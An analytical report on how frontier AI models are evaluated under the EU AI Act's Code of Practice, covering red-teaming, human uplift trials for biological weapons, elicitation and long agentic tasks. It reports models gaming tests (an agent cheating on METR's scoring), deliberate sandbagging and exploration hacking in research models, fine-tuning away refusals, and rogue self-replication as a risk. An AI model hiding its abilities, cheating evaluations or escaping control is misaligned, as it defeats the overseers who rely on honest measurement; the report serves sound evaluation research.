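The validation view again seems the most convincing, because it separates two claims that deserve different levels of trust. Expert red-teaming has repeatedly led developers to fix real weaknesses, which is the practical success that the German middle level requires. The lack of a common protocol doesn't change that, but it limits what a provider can conclude when testers find no weaknesses.

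Article 55 expressly requires adversarial testing, so a provider must do it even if it has not signed the Code. For biological weapons and sophisticated hacking, the provider will probably need human experts as well as automated attackers.

Appendix 3.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires signatories to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, using at least state-of-the-art techniques. The depth of testing must reflect how far the case for release depends on those safeguards. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability "Critical" under its own framework, so the case for releasing that model depends heavily on its safeguards. A brief exercise would be hard to defend there, though it might be enough for a model that could do little harm even without safeguards.

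After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an older one. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The measure also lists public competitions of the kind OpenAI ran as an example of monitoring. Such competitions can add many more tester-days than a company could fit in before launch, but they cannot replace the full assessment before release.

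## Human uplift trials

Expert red-teamers can judge how dangerous a model's advice is, but they cannot easily tell whether someone with less training could act on it. A human uplift trial tests this by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. Of the methods in use, it comes closest to measuring the risk that AI will help someone cause mass harm, but it is slow and expensive, and small trials can miss large effects.

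### How a trial works

The organisers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, such as novices with no laboratory training. They then assign each person at random to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, the more capable ones might prefer one group, and their success would look like an effect of the model.

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the trial uses a proxy task that needs similar skills. The task can be writing a plan, solving problems on a computer, or doing laboratory work with safer materials. Scorers who do not know which group each person was in then mark the results, and the organisers compare the groups' success rates.

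*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The organisers randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. They labelled their samples with secret codes, and two coordinators who did no scoring collected and mixed the samples so that the scorers could not guess which group each one came from. The team also registered its main measure of success before the trial began, so it could not switch to a more striking one afterwards.

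There is no placebo for an AI model, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Participants therefore always know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they try.

### Why rare success needs many participants

Absolute uplift is the success rate with a model minus the rate without it, and relative uplift is the first rate divided by the second. If 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% succeed with it, the absolute uplift is 10 percentage points and the relative uplift is 2. Relative uplift can sound alarming when hardly anyone succeeds. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 is fourfold but adds only three successes per 1,000 attempts. To estimate harm, evaluators need the absolute figure and a guess at how many people would try.

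Let p₀ be the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)² people in each group. In every row of the table below, the model doubles the success rate.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
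| 30% | 60% | 40 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

The numbers grow so quickly because the formula divides by the square of the absolute uplift, which shrinks as the task gets harder.

Active Site's trial had this problem. Its organisers had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. In fact, 5 of 76 people in the control group (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the AI group (5.2%) did. At the control group's actual rate, the trial would have needed about 320 people per group to detect a doubling of that rate, roughly four times as many as took part.

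### Trials with written plans

Participants in the first trials wrote plans. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students planned how to create a biological threat, either with GPT-4 or with the internet alone. Plans made with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND, a US research institute, published a similar study the same month and also found no significant difference. The models sometimes refused requests from RAND's participants, whereas OpenAI had supplied a less restricted version.

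Anthropic found a clearer effect in 2025. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic was the only one of seven developers with such a trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Zhang and colleagues report that the result contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

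Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a harder task. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, each of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But every protocol contained at least one fatal error, and Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the average had fallen below 1.8.

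Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 errors in a previous trial, fewer than its successor, Opus 4.6. The difference is more plausibly due to the small groups, or to the extra day over which the earlier participants could spread their 16 hours, than to an unlikely decline in biology knowledge between the two models.

Anthropic's later comparison groups were smaller still. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 gave significant uplift to seven chemists, compared with three who had only the internet. If the outcome were success or failure, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least six of the seven succeeded and all three controls failed (p ≈ 0.03). In a biology exercise for the same model, all five teams of three used it.

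Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes no internet-only group. In one exercise, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. They may well have been right, but their opinions do not measure uplift.

### Computer tasks and laboratory work

Zhang and colleagues found large effects on biology problems solved at a computer. Novices with access to several AI models got over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The relative uplift, the first success rate divided by the second, is about 3.5.

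The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. All the written and multiple-choice answers came from just ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants did programming tasks.

Results from laboratories are weaker. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked beginners to carry out a common but complex procedure using either OpenAI's o1 and the internet or the internet alone. Their pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result. They found it more useful for observing where people relied on the model, which helps identify where safeguards might block misuse without hindering legitimate work.

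In Active Site's trial, the AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, with a relative uplift of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. On one of the easier tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

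Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was larger in the AI group. Counting steps gives more information about each participant, which helps when few people finish, but completing most of the steps does not produce a virus. After the trial, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated a relative uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

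### Why the results diverge

A model can write a plan or solve a computer problem almost by itself, but laboratory work also depends on manual skill. The size of the uplift and the number of participants needed to detect it therefore differ between these kinds of task.

Suppose that 30% of novices can produce a sound plan without a model and 90% can with one, but only 10% of those with a sound plan can carry it out by hand. In a trial that scores plans, the absolute uplift would be 60 points, and fewer than ten people per group could be enough to detect it. In a trial that scores finished work, the success rate would rise from 3% to 9%. The relative uplift is 3 in both cases, but the second trial would need about 240 people per group. A significant result for plans can therefore be consistent with an insignificant one in the laboratory.

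Poor advice may also have held back Active Site's participants. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set, a problem a model could solve on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

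The 29 were probably more able than average, so better advice might not have raised everyone else to 41%. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that manual skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a trial with current models could find more uplift.

People also differ in how well they use AI. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A determined attacker might practise for months, so a trial with briefly trained volunteers can underestimate the danger.

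### What the control group may use

Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so an "internet-only" group can use AI unless the organisers block it. Zhang and colleagues told the control group to use a search setting that hides these answers. Active Site blocked AI tools on its network and on the laptops and phones it supplied. Only 4 of the 76 people in its control group later reported using AI.

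If some participants in the control group use AI anyway, the measured uplift shrinks. Suppose the true uplift is 20 points, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses an equally good model. The measured uplift will then be about 15 points, and the trial will need nearly twice as many participants to detect it.

A strict ban makes the control group less realistic, because hardly any real attacker would work without AI. Organisers can use a control group without AI to measure how much the model helps in total, or one with an older model to measure how much the new one adds to what people already have. Anthropic included both kinds of group in its Mythos Preview trial, although it defines uplift relative to the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker.

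METR, which evaluates frontier models, left out the AI-free group in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 to make a piece of AI training software run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot used an AI research task, not a weapons-related one, but the design would work for either.

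However, comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a growing danger. If the success rate rises from 10% to 15%, 20% and 25% over three generations, each trial shows a gain of only 5 percentage points, although the total gain is 15. A developer that relies on this design should keep one fixed baseline, either a group without AI or the same old model each time.

### Whether uplift trials are state of the art

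The main argument for placing uplift trials at the state of the art is that other methods can only measure uplift indirectly. Expert opinion is a poor substitute. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a strong record of forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before Active Site's results came out. Respondents forecast that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, far above the actual figures. The Code also lists uplift studies as an example method, but this adds only a little support.

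The argument for classing uplift trials as state of science rests mostly on the time and staff they need. One of Active Site's organisers, writing for METR (2026), reports that a team of four took more than a year to set up and run the trial, and that four new frontier models came out during it. The analysis appeared six months after the last session. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Eight weeks in the laboratory would have filled most of that interval, without counting recruitment or analysis.

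Money is less of an obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Even if the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial large enough to detect a doubling would cost about $8 million. A frontier AI company could afford that but might not find enough people who know how to run such a trial.

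The level depends on the kind of trial.

| Kind of trial | Most plausible level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written plans | State of the art | Anthropic has repeatedly completed such trials in time for a release |
| Computer tasks | State of the art | The method has produced clear results with commercial models |
| Laboratory work, separate from any release | Close to the state of the art | Active Site completed a careful trial, but it was too small to settle the main question |
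| Laboratory work before every release | State of science | The trials take too long for current release schedules |

On the adoption view, all four kinds fall below established practice. The tiny control groups are a good reason to require larger ones but not to give up the method, though someone who thinks no method is mature could cite them. Trials of hacking ability should be easier to enlarge than biology trials, since participants need only a computer, and software can check whether an attack worked.

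The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* as the written guidance for uplift studies. As the title indicates, they are not yet a settled standard, but a provider that follows them has some evidence that its protocol is "standardised" in the sense of Article 55. The provider should also record the sample-size calculation, the control group's permitted tools, the scoring rules and the exact model version before the trial starts.

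### When a developer would have to run one

Signatories have less freedom to choose an equally advanced alternative now that models have overtaken experts on biology benchmarks, because a high score does not rule out danger or show how much a novice would gain. In that situation, Mougan and colleagues would move to a more demanding test if its burden is proportionate.

The duty is clearest for a company that justifies releasing a model by arguing that people would gain little from it. An uplift trial is the only method that tests this claim directly, and a trial in which participants write plans takes only days. A company that skipped the trial would need other strong evidence for its claim.

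A company that assumes its model is dangerous has less to learn from a trial. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and applies safeguards accordingly. Testing whether those safeguards hold is then more urgent. The company still needs a trial if it wants to claim that the model would not help experts develop new weapons. This is harder to study because suitable participants are scarce.

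A full laboratory trial before release would be hard to demand from most developers. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using the results to check the faster tests that developers run on each model. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial later finds a problem, which it cannot do once it has published the model's weights. For a highly capable open-weight model, the AI Office would therefore have a much stronger case for delaying the release until the trial is complete.

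### When an older model's trial can stand in

If a trial found that an older model gave dangerous help, a developer can reasonably assume that a more capable successor would too, and focus on safeguards. A finding of little or no uplift does not justify a similar assumption about a newer model. Active Site's result for mid-2025 models cannot rule out uplift from a 2026 model, especially since newer models avoid some of the errors that held participants back.

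Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier", because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. As with Claude Opus 4.7, skipping them is reasonable only if unsaturated tests show no gain in the relevant skills. The comparison should also cover new tools, because a model that can search the literature or run laboratory software may help a novice more than its benchmark scores suggest.

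The same problem arises within a single release, because developers often run trials on an early version of a model to save time. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests to check that the early version was about as capable as the final one. For Mythos 5, Anthropic made no direct comparison but expected the two to be similar. A signatory to the Code would find the first approach much easier to defend.

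## Fine-tuning and other elicitation methods

An uplift trial can understate a model's danger because participants use the model badly. Tests without human participants can also understate it. A model may fail a task it could do because it refuses, misreads the instructions, lacks a tool or runs out of computing time, which evaluators call under-elicitation. It may also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if evaluators report a model's ability without the elicitation method, their claim covers only one test configuration.

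### What evaluators can change

Evaluators have several ways to bring a score closer to the model's real ability:

- Prompting: they rewrite the instructions or show the model a few worked examples.
- Tools and scaffolding: they give the model a web browser or a command line, and software that organises its work into steps.
- Test-time compute: they let the model work for longer, or make several attempts and keep the best.
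- Removing refusals: they test a "helpful-only" version.
- Further training: they fine-tune the model on correct examples (supervised fine-tuning) or reward its successful attempts (reinforcement learning).

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

Computing time alone can greatly change a result. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI varied how many tokens (word fragments) a model could use on each hacking task. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software tasks by about 25%, but scores on a health benchmark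 stopped rising within the usual budget. UK AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from extra compute than older ones. This could lead providers to misapply the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. Suppose an old and a new model both score 40% with a small compute budget, but with a large one the old model scores 45% and the new model 60%. A provider that tested only with the small budget would wrongly conclude that the new model was no more capable.

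### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Measure 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and Appendix 3.2 holds the elicitation used in them to the same standard. A signatory can therefore breach its commitment by running an excellent hacking benchmark with poor tools.

The techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. The appendix also sets two minimum conditions:

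- The signatory must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in its own risk scenarios.
- It must match the expected use of the model, including the tools and scaffolding in planned products. Products built on similar models count too, if the signatory knows about them and cannot exclude a similar use.

Neither condition depends on what other providers do. If criminals routinely gave models better tools than providers did, copying the rest of the industry would not be enough.

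Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams also need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning is compulsory. Fine-tuning appears in a list that begins with "such as", alongside prompt engineering, tools, scaffolding, rate limits and test-time compute. The list joins its items with "and", whereas the list of evaluation methods in Measure 3.2 uses "and/or". The drafters may therefore have expected providers to combine the techniques, but "such as" normally introduces examples, and the word "and" alone is weak evidence of a duty to use them all.

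The minimum conditions provide a better argument for requiring fine-tuning. If a relevant attacker could fine-tune the model, the signatory has to match that ability, and it is hard to see how it could do so without fine-tuning. The same applies if no other method reliably removes sandbagging. Fine-tuning is therefore compulsory in some cases, though not in general.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

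OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with fine-tuning before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million for computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

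The training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Its scores on many biology tests rose substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, so testing it alone would have shown nothing about its knowledge. The trained version scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%.

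Training barely improved the model's performance on hacking tasks. The original model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. Without hints, even the trained version completed none of the simulated network attacks.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained model beat the company's closed model o3 only once, by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level, so the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

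The study may have underestimated the model's maximum capability, because Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolding and fairly small training sets. They also acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker might likewise get more from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro than its score as released suggests, because that score does not measure how much hacking skill further training could restore.

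### Whether training recovers hidden ability

To study sandbagging, researchers train models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The password reveals the model's true ability, so they can check whether other methods recover it. *The Elicitation Game* found that fine-tuning was the most effective method, worked examples in the prompt helped somewhat, and steering the network's internal activity was not effective.

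In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether one team could detect abilities that another team had hidden in models. The first team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities by imitating a weaker model. The second team had 160 person-hours to find them without training any models. It classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly suspected all three harmless models. With 80 more hours and permission to train, it classified two correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

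Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the team confirmed this for one of them only after the contest. But harmless models sometimes improved too, by 10 percentage points in one case, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training the models only to stop refusing recovered none of the hidden ability.

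Training can also teach a model something new. One sandbagging model gained about 35 points on a hacking test after training, although its password revealed only 13 points of hidden ability. At noughts and crosses against a predictable opponent, models reached near-perfect scores by copying the demonstrated moves. This is another reason to keep the final test questions separate from those used for elicitation. For safety decisions, though, overestimating a model somewhat is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

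Reinforcement learning strengthens successful behaviour that the model happens to try, so it can fail to recover a skill the model rarely shows. If a model shows a skill in one of every 10,000 attempts, a training run of 8,000 attempts has a 45% chance of containing no example to reward (0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid good attempts, and reinforcement learning then failed to recover their abilities in biology and AI research tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, which supplies correct examples, recovered them quickly. A provider that uses only reinforcement learning could therefore miss a hidden ability.

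These studies do not show that commercial models sandbag, because the researchers trained their models to do it. Taylor and colleagues warn that the full capabilities of such models may be easier to elicit than those of models that sandbag without being trained to. Supervised fine-tuning also needs a correct example, which evaluators may not have for a task that human experts cannot do.

### What developers disclose

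In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the disclosures of eight developers with Appendix 3.2.

| Developer and model | Elicitation disclosed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Test-time compute, scaffolding, repeated prompt improvements, tools and helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Multiple attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompting and custom training, including helpful-only versions |
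| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolding, tools, prompting and up to 50 attempts |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None |

None of the entries clearly describes training a model to improve a dangerous skill. OpenAI's card does not specify which tests used its custom training, scaffolding or prompting.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also includes an indicator for elicitation. The indicator measures how openly companies describe their methods, so a company can do well on it without matching the elicitation efforts of a capable attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's framework named fine-tuning as a technique but gave no evidence that the company's efforts would match those of likely misusers.

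### Cost, security and when to stop

Longer test runs are affordable for a company that trains systemic-risk models. Running 200 tasks at 50 million tokens each uses 10 billion tokens, which costs $20,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. Tasks that would take a person a week cost more, since each can require billions of tokens by UK AISI's estimate. Worst-case fine-tuning costs more still and needs experts to collect suitable data, but the company already has the training systems.

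Security is a more serious concern, because a version that excels at biology and never refuses would be more dangerous if stolen than the public product. Appendix 3.4 therefore requires security measures when evaluators get deeper access, and OpenAI kept its trained versions private. The risk justifies restricting who handles such a model, but not skipping the test.

The hardest problem in elicitation is knowing when to stop. In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance kept rising as the institute multiplied the computing budget, with no sign of a plateau. A score measured while performance is still rising is only a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute no longer lets models complete harder tasks, but this work is unfinished.

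For misuse risks, the practical minimum under the Code is that the provider must elicit the model's capabilities at least as fully as the attackers in its scenarios could. The provider can then add a margin for better techniques. Loss of control may involve no attacker, so the main guide for that risk is how much compute and which tools the model will have in use.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, and people often publish versions of open models with the refusals removed. A novice can therefore benefit from a specialist's work. The provider should assume skilled fine-tuning even if the attackers in its scenarios are novices who lack the skill to do it themselves.

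OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should test feasible malicious changes, including fine-tuning. OpenAI completed its study of worst-case fine-tuning in time to inform the release, so the method has the practical success that German law requires for its middle level, the state of the art. Use by one developer is not enough to make it established practice.

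OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than open models already available. This comparison helps show what a release adds, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases could eventually reach a dangerous level. The comparison also goes out of date quickly, since UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models only four to eight months behind closed ones. A provider therefore also needs an absolute limit on how dangerous a released model can be.

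### Closed models

Outsiders normally cannot retrain a closed model, so attackers mostly have to get around its safeguards. Evaluators can use a helpful-only version with good tools and ample compute as a reasonable substitute for a successful jailbreak, as Wallace and colleagues did with o3. They need to fine-tune the model for a dangerous skill if the provider sells fine-tuning access that could be misused, or if the provider's risk scenarios include stolen weights.

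Helpful-only testing does not solve sandbagging, however, because training against refusals recovered no hidden ability in Taylor and colleagues' contest. They recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself to remove possible sandbagging. This method is still close to the state of science, since the evidence comes from research models. But training on a few examples takes little effort, and a signatory that skips it needs another credible way to meet its duty to minimise sandbagging.

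### Placement and the resulting duty

| Technique | Most plausible level | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, tools and repeated attempts | Established practice | Required | Required |
| Large compute budgets | State of the art | Required where scores are still rising, at least up to a relevant attacker's means | Same |
| Testing without refusals | State of the art | Required for misuse risks | Required for misuse risks |
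| Fine-tuning for a dangerous skill | State of the art | Required if misuse could be severe | Required only if attackers could plausibly retrain the model |
| Training to remove sandbagging | State of science, close to the state of the art | Advisable, and hard to omit without an alternative | Same |

These placements follow the validation view. If maturity depended on adoption instead, elicitation in general might count as established practice, but public disclosures would not support requiring fine-tuning. Supporters of research-stage methods would make the methods in the last row compulsory. Someone who thinks no method is mature would treat every score as a lower bound on the model's capability, which is sensible whenever a provider cannot show that further elicitation no longer improves the score.

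A provider that has not signed the Code can hardly claim that a test reflects the state of the art if refusals or a small token budget determined the score, even though Article 55 does not mention elicitation. The provider's written protocol should also cover the token limits, the refusal rate and any further training. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers prompts and settings but not fine-tuning, so providers have to write the fine-tuning part of the protocol themselves.

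## Long agentic task evaluations

Tools and token budgets matter most when a model works alone on a task that would take a person hours or days. Testers use such tasks mainly to assess cyberattack and loss-of-control risks, since both could involve a model carrying out a long series of steps without help. Short automated tests mostly cover single steps, so testers learn little from them about whether a model can recover from an error partway through.

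### How a test works

Testers build an environment, usually an isolated computer system with the files and programs that the task needs. They connect the model to scaffolding to form an agent, then give the agent written instructions, tools such as a command line, and a limit on tokens and time. When the agent stops, a program checks the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that takes a skilled person about eight hours: making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions.

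METR, which ran that study, gets most of its human times by paying professionals to do the same tasks from the same instructions. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so two and eight hours give √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. These professionals know their field but not the particular project. When METR tried the method on fixes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task rated at eight hours may therefore take someone who knows the project about an hour.

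METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest of the procedure. The testers adjust the scaffolding on a small set of practice tasks, then run each test task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of completing the task. This takes at least one to two weeks, which usually fits within the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate.

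### Deriving a time horizon

METR summarises the results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so the horizon does not measure how long an agent can run.

Suppose an agent gets these invented results:

| Time a person needs | Success rate | Odds of success | Natural log of the odds |
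|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 2 hours | 67% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 33% | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| 16 hours | 20% | 1/4 | −1.39 |

The odds are the number of successes per failure, and here they halve whenever the task length doubles. The log of the odds therefore falls in a straight line as the log of the task length rises. METR assumes a line of this kind for every agent:

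ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time and β is the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon, which is 4 hours in the example. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and solving for t gives h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1, as in the table, the 80% horizon is 1 hour. An agent with the same 50% horizon but β = 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

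Real results do not fall exactly on a line, so METR uses logistic regression to find the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gets a confidence interval by repeating the calculation on new random samples drawn from its tasks and runs.

Better results can lower a model's 50% time horizon, because the horizon is estimated from a fitted curve. When METR (2026) altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A provider should therefore report both horizons, along with the raw success rates.

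A 50% horizon also doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain by trying again. On tasks close to its horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, five attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%, rather than the 97% expected if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success.

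### Where measurement stands

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. That set of tasks is no longer hard enough for the newest models. According to Understanding AI, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

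The interval was so wide because the set had few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR (2026) had timed people on five of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or longer, and relied on estimates for the rest.

METR's next measurement, of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, was less reliable because of cheating. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. It considered none of these figures robust. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs with 20 honest successes, 50 cases of cheating and 30 ordinary failures, the success rate under these three rules would be 20%, 40% and 70%. Counting cheating as failure gives the most defensible main figure, but it is a lower bound, because an agent that cheated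 might have been able to do the work honestly.

On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of models now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, on which models did worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

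The longer tasks extend the range of measurement, but perhaps only briefly. If the longest tasks in a set are eight times as long as the leading model's horizon, and that horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach their length in about 11 months.

UK AISI also measures hacking ability by task length, though the results depend heavily on the token budget. In a separate test, it has models attack simulated networks. These attacks are closer to the danger the Code describes than METR's general software tasks are. METR's research tasks are more relevant to the risk that a model might speed up AI development beyond human control.

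### Evidence that the method works

Several organisations independently use long agentic tasks to test commercial models, which is good evidence of the practical success that the German middle level requires. In January, METR moved its tests to Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework. Other evaluators can also use Inspect to adopt the basic method without building everything themselves.

The results have also informed judgements about risk. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Based on this and other evidence, METR judged that the model was a low-risk improvement, both for automating AI research and for "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. The estimate did not need to be precise, because even the top of the interval was under six hours. However,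 OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report before publication, which limits its value as independent evidence.

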